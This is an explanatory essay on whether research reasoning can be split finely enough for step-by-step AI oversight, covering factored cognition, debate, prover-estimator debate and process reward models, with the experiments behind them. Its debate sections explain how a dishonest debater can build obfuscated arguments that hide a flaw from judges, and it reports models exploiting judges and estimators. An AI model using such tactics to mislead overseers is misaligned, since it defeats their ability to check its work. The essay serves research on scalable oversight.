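# Can research-level reasoning be decomposed finely enough for step-by-step oversight?

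## What step-by-step oversight assumes about reasoning

Step-by-step oversight means judging a piece of reasoning by checking its parts one at a time, with little knowledge of the rest. AI safety researchers became interested in it because they expect AI systems to produce work that no person can assess as a whole. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives examples including economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. Training a model on a task requires a way to score its results. The rules of Go determine who won, and a person can check the labels on photographs, but useful evidence about a city's transport plan takes about ten years to arrive.

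A judge who cannot assess the whole may still be able to assess the parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a code change too large for a person to review carefully. Another system claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library the live system runs. A person can look that up quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

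Step-by-step oversight works only if the reasoning can be divided into steps that an overseer can check. Several proposals for overseeing AI assume that it can, though they do not all make the same assumption about how.

### Splitting a question

The broadest of these ideas is factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that worked on machine-assisted deliberation, defines it as breaking learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The people or programs doing the tasks do not know the big picture. In the page's thought experiment, someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who get 15 minutes each and reply at once. If every copy also has 100 copies of its own, the two layers add up to about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year, though nobody thinks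 for longer than 15 minutes.

Multiplication is well suited to step-by-step oversight. To find 47 × 36, a person can ask one helper for 47 × 30, another for 47 × 6, and a third to add the results. The answers are 1,410, 282 and 1,692. No helper needs to know what the numbers are for, and a judge can check each answer on its own. It is easy to forget that the split is also a step to check, since 47 × 36 must equal 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6. If the person had mistakenly split 36 into 30 and 5, all three helpers could have done their sums correctly and the final answer would still be wrong.

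Christiano and colleagues also work through an open question, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. They split it into usefulness, cost and possible risks, then split those again. Estimating construction cost, for instance, becomes finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. These parts are harder to separate. Ridership depends on waiting times, which depend on the budget, so the helpers' answers depend on one another. Combining the answers also takes value judgments, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can confirm that each listed risk is real, but checking items one at a time can't show that the list is complete, and the paper's own outline ends in an ellipsis. Christiano and colleagues respond that the split need not be efficient, as long as it helps at all.

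### Five proposals

Paul Christiano named the endless version of the thought experiment HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. This produces an infinite tree of people, each delegating parts of a question to copies of the tree. In a later variant, strong HCH, a person can go back to the same copy and continue the conversation. Nobody can build either one, but *Epistemology of HCH* describes HCH as an ideal for a question-answerer aligned with a given person, and as the target of practical training schemes.

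In one such scheme, iterated amplification, a person splits a question into sub-questions, has the current model answer them, and combines the replies. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only what the person could answer unaided. Those answers then help the person with slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written algorithm, not a person, split the problems, and they say the experiments do not address whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

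*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime.

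Process supervision and outcome supervision are ways of training a model. In Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result only, and process supervision gives it on every step, including the last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in symbols. For a problem $x$, the outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is a sum over the steps,

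$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $z_{1:t}$ stands for the steps up to and including step $t$. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a verifier exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure, and a model can earn one by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. Process rewards are harder to collect, and a model can more easily exploit them if the designer specifies them badly.

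In the formula, the score for a step depends on all the steps before it, so the judge needs to see the earlier reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw the problem, the whole attempted solution and a correct reference solution. Process supervision therefore evaluates reasoning step by step, but with far more context than factored cognition would allow.

### Three claims about decomposition

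People who say that reasoning can be decomposed may mean any of three things, and the truth of one does not settle the others.

People who say that research-level reasoning can be decomposed may mean that a finished argument, such as a written proof or case, splits into steps that someone can check. They may mean that the work leading to the argument, with its failed attempts, changed goals and new definitions, could have been done in small pieces without anyone keeping track of the whole. Or they may mean that the pieces are small enough for the available judge, which depends on the judge as much as on the argument.

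Irving and colleagues give an example of a step that a judge can check without understanding the subject. Two systems are debating a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, and have narrowed their dispute to one inference. They agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows basic mathematics but has no idea what a functor is can tell that the free functor must then be unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could sneak in a flawed inference that merely looks logical, since a step can be short and still be too hard for the judge to check.

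Debate requires a finished argument that can be broken into parts, at least along the disputed path, until the judge can evaluate the last part. The systems can find their answers by any method, including one that can't be broken down this way. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that debate could work even where finding good sub-questions is superhumanly difficult.

Debate does need an honest debater who can find the bad step, which can be very hard. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces so hard that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, even when both sides know there is one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form a human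 could judge. The 2025 protocol goes back to splitting the question into sub-claims. One system proposes them, the other assigns a probability to each, and the first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. A debater who suspects a hidden flaw can assign low probabilities without having found it.

The protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not change the conclusion much. It rejects arguments that are too sensitive to these changes, even if they are correct. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute to how they had defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

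HCH requires that the search for an answer can be split into sub-questions, since nobody in the tree knows the answer beforehand. Iterated amplification requires only that each round of splitting improve on what the model could do alone. The trained model may end up treating the problem as a whole, in a way that looks nothing like the person's sub-questions. Critics doubt that even this weaker assumption holds for hard problems, because working out what to ask may be most of the work.

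What process supervision assumes about reasoning depends on what the model writes down. If the model writes a tidy solution, the finished argument has to divide into steps that the annotator can judge. If it writes out its actual working, including false starts, the annotator is judging part of a search. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. That rule is sensible for school word problems but would be odd for research, where solvers may learn what to try next from an attempt they later abandon.

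Outcome supervision needs none of the three claims, only some way to tell whether the final answer is right.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 99.9% of steps, whether the step is good or bad, and its errors are independent. The chance that it judges all of 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

That sounds like a disaster for long arguments, but it mixes up two kinds of error. If the argument is correct, every mistake the judge makes is a false alarm. If it contains a single bad step, the judge still catches that step 99.9% of the time. What happens to the argument as a whole then depends on what people do with an objection:

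| Rule | A correct argument passes | An argument with one bad step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the argument on any objection | 37% | 0.04% |
| Reject only if a second, independent judge upholds the objection | 99.9% | 0.2% |

The first rule is very safe but nearly useless, because it rejects most good work. Rechecking the flagged steps fixes this with little extra work, since only about one step in a thousand is flagged. Debate instead halves the argument repeatedly, which reduces 1,000 steps to one in about ten rounds. The judge then rules on that one step, so the judge's errors have little chance to accumulate.

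A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If one step in a thousand is bad, a judge who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches no errors. Evaluations should therefore count false alarms and missed errors separately.

The same multiplication appears in arguments about language models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the best-known version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun: if each token (a word or part of a word) has error probability $e$, the chance that a sequence of $n$ tokens is correct falls as $(1-e)^n$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how many steps a model can take before its success rate drops to $s$. With accuracy $p$ per step, that number is about $\ln s / \ln p$. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of getting every step right falls to a half after about 693 steps; at 99.99%, it does so after about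 6,930.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, but Sinha and colleagues found that in real models they are not. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and fell further when the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reason before answering.

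Human or machine judges can fail together in a similar way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates systematic errors, which come from gaps in knowledge and recur across samples, from idiosyncratic errors, which vary. A second judge helps with idiosyncratic errors. But if both judges misread the same definition, the lower row of the table is wrong, and adding more judges who share the misreading would not correct it. The problem is worse when a dishonest debater chooses where to put the flaw, because the debater will look for steps on which this judge is unreliable. The 99.9% figure is an average over ordinary steps, so it is a poor guide to the judge's reliability on those steps.

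### Formal proof

In mathematics, formal proofs can bring the error rate per step close to zero, because they spell out an argument so that a program can check every inference from the axioms. Most recent formal proofs use the language Lean, whose main library of definitions and theorems is Mathlib. A small program called the kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the tools that help build a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and don't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The same applies to a proof written by an AI system. Checking also doesn't depend on a single program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second complete checker that can verify all of Mathlib, though it runs 20 to 50% slower than the original.

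Formal proof changes the judge's job more than it abolishes it. Someone still has to do the statement check, that is, confirm that the sentence the proof establishes means what people take the theorem to say. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a statement that uses this subtraction carelessly may have a flawless proof and the wrong meaning. For high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI", Lean's reference manual advises people to write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted environment. A separate tool then replays the submitted proof against it. (Anyone training a model can use the kernel's verdict on the whole proof as an outcome reward, so a check that runs step by step need not mean process supervision.)

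### Discovery and justification

The kernel checks only the finished argument, not the process that produced it. Philosophers of science have long drawn this distinction. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, credits Hans Reichenbach with coining the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938 to separate how scientists actually develop theories from the rational reconstruction of them. Karl Popper had drawn a similarly sharp line in 1934. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry, he wrote that conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis" nor to be open to it, and he held that logic could examine only the tests that come afterwards.

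If Popper was right, a judge could check a finished argument step by step but could not check the search that led to it in the same way. Many later philosophers disagreed. Herbert Simon and others treated discovery as problem-solving, a search through a space of possible states guided by rules of thumb. One rule was to divide a problem into sub-problems and begin with the one that has the fewest unknowns. This is close to factored cognition, though it predates language models by decades. The encyclopedia entry also gives the objection that scientific problems are often ill defined, so somebody has to settle what the goal is and where to look before such rules can be applied.

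Justification also happens during discovery. A mathematician who finds a gap in an unfinished proof may repair it, change the theorem, or work on something else, and in each case the check is part of the search.

### Why test the assumption on mathematics

Mathematics is unusually well suited to step-by-step oversight. Definitions are explicit, a proof is supposed to show its steps, and combining those steps doesn't require trade-offs such as cost against convenience. Irving and colleagues worried about questions in which a judge must weigh many lines of evidence, or in which people use concepts they cannot formalise. A judge checking a written proof mostly avoids both problems. If step-by-step checking fails even in mathematics, that is strong evidence against it elsewhere. Success would be weaker evidence that it works elsewhere, because there is no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel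 for checking, say, a transit plan.

A single error can do more damage in mathematics than in most subjects, though. One false lemma may invalidate a proof, whereas an argument built from many weak pieces of evidence can still hold if one of them is wrong. The historical record is also skewed, because letters and drafts tend to survive when the search for a proof succeeded.

Three questions apply to any episode of research, whether people or AI did the work. Could someone have checked the finished argument in steps? Could someone have checked the search in steps while it was going on? What did the actual checking miss? The first two questions concern judges who lack expert knowledge of the field, because proposals for step-by-step oversight are meant for them. An expert who reads a proof line by line with the whole field in mind therefore doesn't count as an example. For the third question,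 it matters whether the error was in an inference, a definition, or the statement that everyone thought they were proving.

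## Experiments in which people worked on one piece at a time

One direct way to test factored cognition is to give people a hard problem and let each of them work on it only briefly. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, who later co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, proposed a game of this kind called relay programming. A player spends ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then passes the notes and code to someone who has never seen them. Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans describe the results in *Solving math problems by relay*.

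### Ten minutes each

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need some programming. Each has a single answer, which the site checks automatically. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are 190,569,291, too many to list by hand, but a short program can count them. It needs a function that counts the ways to make a number n from parts no larger than k. Each such sum either contains a k or doesn't, so the function can add the count for n − k to the count for n with parts no larger than k − 1. A programmer could write and test that function in ten minutes without knowing about the number 100, but someone who understands the puzzle has to think of asking for it.

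103 programmers volunteered. In 48 hours of work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) gives slightly different counts, with 98 sign-ups and 281 turns, but the same four solutions. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

Relay players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth later cited this as evidence against splitting up hard problems. But the 281 turns average about seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes, so many relays ended before they had used as much time as one person might have needed. Ought also notes that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone. Nobody timed a matching group of solo players, so Goldhaber and Evans say only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient.

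The failure of the longest relay is harder to excuse. It ran to 41 players, or nearly seven hours, on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. The code tracked which digits had appeared, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The players made substantial progress, but none of them found that line in the ten minutes each had. Project Euler showed them that an answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. On another puzzle, after 13 attempts, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001, which the site also counts as wrong.

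How much a player could do depended heavily on what the previous player had left. One player, commenting on the write-up, recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. The same player got furthest when there was a specific task to do. For example, one puzzle about primes needed a fast function to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write it without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug, the player wrote, was different because it often takes an understanding of both the problem and the code.

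Players adapted by labelling their notes and striking out dead ends so that others knew what to skip. Some spent whole turns tidying the document and listing next steps. Whoever tidies has to decide which abandoned ideas are worth keeping, which is hard without having seen the whole search.

Relay let players read everything their predecessors had written, if they had time. Mosaic, another of Ought's programs, was stricter. It arranged the work as a tree of questions and showed each participant one node at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Late in 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most of the questions were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, which one person can answer in five to ten minutes each. The groups needed at least one to two hours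 per question, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer these questions reliably with more time and practice, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Judging arguments about film reviews

Overseers mostly need to judge work, not produce it. In the Ought report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues (2020) asked whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were true and some false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, backing it with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations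 from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the main claim, and at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the case had about four steps on average, and each judge saw one of them. Some judges rated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others rated a single subclaim shown with its quotations. At least four people rated each step from 0 to 100%, and the researchers accepted a claim only if the combined rating for every step passed a threshold.

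Without evidence, the judges were guessing. They classified 20 of 51 claims correctly when they had to choose between true and false. The table gives the results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
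| The claim with quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a longer case (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Evidence clearly helped, but the results don't show whether the extra layer at depth 2 did. The researchers also chose the settings separately for each depth after seeing the data. The depth 2 setting in effect gave the most sceptical judge of each step a veto. With less extreme settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell from 69% to 59% or 55%, not much better than chance. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely.

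Even at its best setting, the method accepted only 10 of 24 true claims, each argued in about four steps. If all steps were equally hard and errors were independent, that would mean judges accepted a sound step about 81% of the time. They would then accept fewer than 2% of sound arguments with 20 steps. This estimate is rough, since some of the true claims had badly built cases, but it suggests that judges would have to be much better before anyone could use the method on long arguments.

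Several of the mistakes happened because judges couldn't see the rest of the text. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who sees only those words may reasonably think of teenagers. Other parts of the review make it clear that the critic means immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation does. Saunders and colleagues found many claims that were more than 60% likely given a quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the full review. A rebuttal could contain only 200 characters, while the relevant context might be spread over a 5,000-character review.

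In another case, the claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had reached a global audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the critic's excitement that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the claim, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations and had nothing to quote that would show this gap. At one of the less extreme settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence.

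True claims could suffer for a related reason. A critic may praise a film by describing scene after scene, without any one sentence revealing much about its quality, and a small tree of quotations loses the overall effect. Saunders and colleagues expect larger trees to help. They also list flaws in the experiment. Whoever chose a claim usually picked one that would suit a depth-2 argument, and some depth-2 judges saw more text than depth-1 judges. Some participants judged several steps of the same case.

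Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later wrote there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups. The newest items on Ought's project page, from 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for building language-model programs out of small steps.

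### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people in every role. Debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers screened the judges for critical reasoning and kept only those who got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them. Their account is qualitative and describes how debaters got away with dishonest arguments and how the researchers responded.

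Some of the tricks had remedies. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination. With an AI system, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead. Debaters also made claims that were each true but together gave a false impression. The researchers responded by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion at all. (The opposing expert in the China example had no such option.)

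None of this helped when neither debater knew where the flaw was. Prime numbers illustrate the problem, because a quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If n is a prime larger than 2, then 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves remainder 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without identifying its factors, 3 and 5.

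RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater points out that it would otherwise have a prime factor below its square root, divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater can run a test like the one above, so both sides know that one of the 1,000 claims is false. To identify the false claim, the honest debater would have to work out which range contains the factor, and repeating this with smaller and smaller ranges would factor the number. A guess will almost certainly pick a true claim. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is.

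Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, since someone could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry more that such arguments are easy to make about anything. To defend a false statement F, a debater can pick a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claim both that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

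In the physics debates, a dishonest debater could do the equivalent by repeatedly choosing subclaims that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. These arguments looked much like honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step. Two honest argument trees each had around 30 nodes when less than half filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a detail to side with the honest debater.

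Expertise did not remove the problem, partly because experts can know an answer without having an argument that a layperson can follow. A physicist, for example, may rightly trust a shortcut that has worked on many similar problems, but has to build a different and much longer argument for the debate. Even if every step of that argument is correct, the physicist may be unable to show the judge that it contains no hidden mistake, or to find the mistake in the opponent's version. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments short enough that random checking would find a single flaw, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many flaws.

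### Paying for well-placed doubt

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, was designed for this situation. Suppose Alice, the prover, defends a false answer with ten subclaims that must all hold. One of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob, the estimator, gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must pick one subclaim and bet on whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and she wins or loses the size of his error. If she says "too low", then nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. The other time it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because Bob's 90% matches the share of subclaims that are true.

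Now suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. If Bob gives the same 90% to each, he can maintain that exactly one must be false, so her answer is wrong. He is completely wrong about the answer but off by only 0.1 on any one subclaim, so Alice can win only 0.1 from him. With 1,000 subclaims she could win only 0.001, and honest and dishonest arguments of this form become nearly impossible to tell apart.

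That is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. Let each subclaim's answer be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. So $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. The protocol's payoffs grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once a dishonest estimator contradicts its own earlier estimates or once the human judge rules on the last claim.

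Proofs do much worse by this measure, because when every step has to hold, $\rho$ equals the number of steps. Ordinary debate repeatedly divides the proof in half, which gives $\rho = 2$ each time, but the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For a proof with 1,024 steps and ten rounds, $\rho^d$ is $2^{10}$, which equals the number of steps. Proofs are therefore the hardest kind of argument for this protocol, even though mathematics may be the easiest subject in which to write out checkable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep the protocol for fuzzier ones.

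*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the scheme. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Otherwise, he picks one at random to continue with, favouring those that matter most to the outcome. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support an assumption when in fact most don't, a paper picked at random from those she lists as supporting it will turn out not to at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false entry could reverse the majority, so Bob can win by pointing this out.

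If a debate goes through three levels like this, with 99 papers or similar pieces of evidence at each, it has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. Running about 190 such debates raises that chance to 95%. Checking everything would mean answering 970,299 questions. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 result held only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on protocols that use people's verdicts but no information about how people reach them. If the final questions in the tree are all different, no such protocol can use substantially fewer than $\rho^d$ questions for a given way of splitting the problem. For an argument in which every step has to hold, the number of steps to check is therefore proportional to the argument's length. Better debating rules cannot overcome the difficulty Barnes and Christiano had with their physics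 problems unless they use something beyond human verdicts. A proof assistant does provide something more, since it allows every step to be checked with little effort, but only for arguments that someone can formalise.

Even when an argument is stable, judges can make systematic errors, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worry that debaters could hide information in the subclaims. Their proof that a good estimator exists relies on a training procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers.

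### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such an estimator. They used two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful, and did not become truthful. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size is not the whole explanation, and that ordinary training cannot find the behaviour that the theory's rewards are meant to produce. They may be right, but results from a model this small are weak evidence for that. Their estimator also learned from the correct label for each subclaim, which a human overseeing a hard problem would not have.

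Other forms of debate have done better. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training models on mathematics problems, both with rewards from a language-model judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Under debate training, scores and accuracy both rose. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) also reports more accurate answers, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

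Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics. In consultancy, one AI system advises the judge unopposed. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* finds that extra rounds of debate made it harder to overfit to the judge's weaknesses. But optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising one against a fixed critic, so much of the gain may come simply from having a critic.

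All of these tests used questions with known answers so researchers could measure accuracy. They provide good evidence that criticism can improve training, but less evidence about obfuscated arguments.

### Small trials and large trees

The trials with people were tiny compared with the scale proposed for factored cognition. Ought's thought experiment uses about 10,000 helpers in two layers of copies. The copies are equally capable and share habits, while relay players were mostly strangers of uneven skill who often needed several turns to learn how to help the next person. AI workers could also practise on thousands of problems, and a tenfold slowdown from splitting a task may not matter much when the extra computing time costs little. Delegation among AI agents has already worked at research level, where a coordinator and sixty agents produced a theorem in 2026, though such agents can have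 far more context than a relay player got in ten minutes.

People can also program well in small pieces. Aghayi and LaToza ran a controlled study of microtask programming, in which developers work on short, self-contained tasks. Code quality did not differ significantly from that of ordinary development, and the approach may suit projects where speed matters most. The relay's poor results are therefore weak evidence against decomposition in general.

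More skill and practice would probably fix the messy notes and perhaps the one-line bug. They would help less when a judge never sees the sentence that changes a quotation's meaning. They also wouldn't remove obfuscated arguments, since the dishonest debater may become more skilled too. Even success on these tasks would have been limited evidence about research-level reasoning, because the claims about film reviews stayed close to the text and one capable programmer could solve each relay puzzle in under two hours.

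## Process supervision, from school problems to research proofs

Ought's experiments covered only a few dozen puzzles and claims. Researchers who train language models have since collected hundreds of thousands of human judgments about single steps of mathematical reasoning. People can't judge every step that a model writes during training, so researchers use these judgments to train a second model, called a process reward model, to estimate how likely each step of a solution is to be correct. By contrast, an outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers were right.

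### Labelling and scoring steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a process reward model. OpenAI trained the model that wrote the solutions to start a new line for each step, and counted every line as one step, whether it only named a variable or expanded and simplified an equation.

Labellers read each solution from the top and marked each line "positive" if it was correct and made progress, "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and "negative" otherwise. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method.

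Labellers stopped at the first line they marked negative. This limited the work, since anyone judging a solution without an answer key already has to look for its first mistake. It also made process and outcome supervision easier to compare, because the two give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake. In an early phase, labellers could replace a bad line with their own and continue, but they often produced long runs of true lines that made no progress.

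Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying the scores of all their lines, which gives the estimated probability that every line is correct. Suppose a 20-line solution gets 0.98 on every line, while a five-line solution gets 0.99 on four lines and 0.75 on the fifth. The products are 0.67 and 0.72, so the five-line solution ranks higher despite its doubtful line. Ranking by the lowest line score would reverse the order. The choice made little difference in their tests, where picking the top-ranked of 1,860 solutions per problem gave 78.2% correct answers with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

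### From grade school to competition problems

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision used grade-school word problems. Uesato and colleagues trained some models only on whether their final answers were right and trained others to imitate human-written worked solutions. They also tried using reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts. People then checked the reasoning behind correct answers.

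| Training | Picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step-level training barely improved the answers but greatly improved the reasoning. For example, a model trained on final answers correctly found that someone uses 12 face masks in two days by multiplying six by two, but it wrote that there are "2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

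Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not carry over to subjects where bad reasoning often leads to good results.

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of much harder competition-style problems, and used a version of GPT-4. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer. The resulting model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for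 the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. In a cleaner test, the researchers used their large process reward model to label identical data for smaller reward models, and those trained on step labels still did clearly better. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because their 9,856 step labels were too few.

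The reward model still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6. The reward model accepted the incorrect step, which was short and sounded reasonable, and a person reading quickly might have accepted it too.

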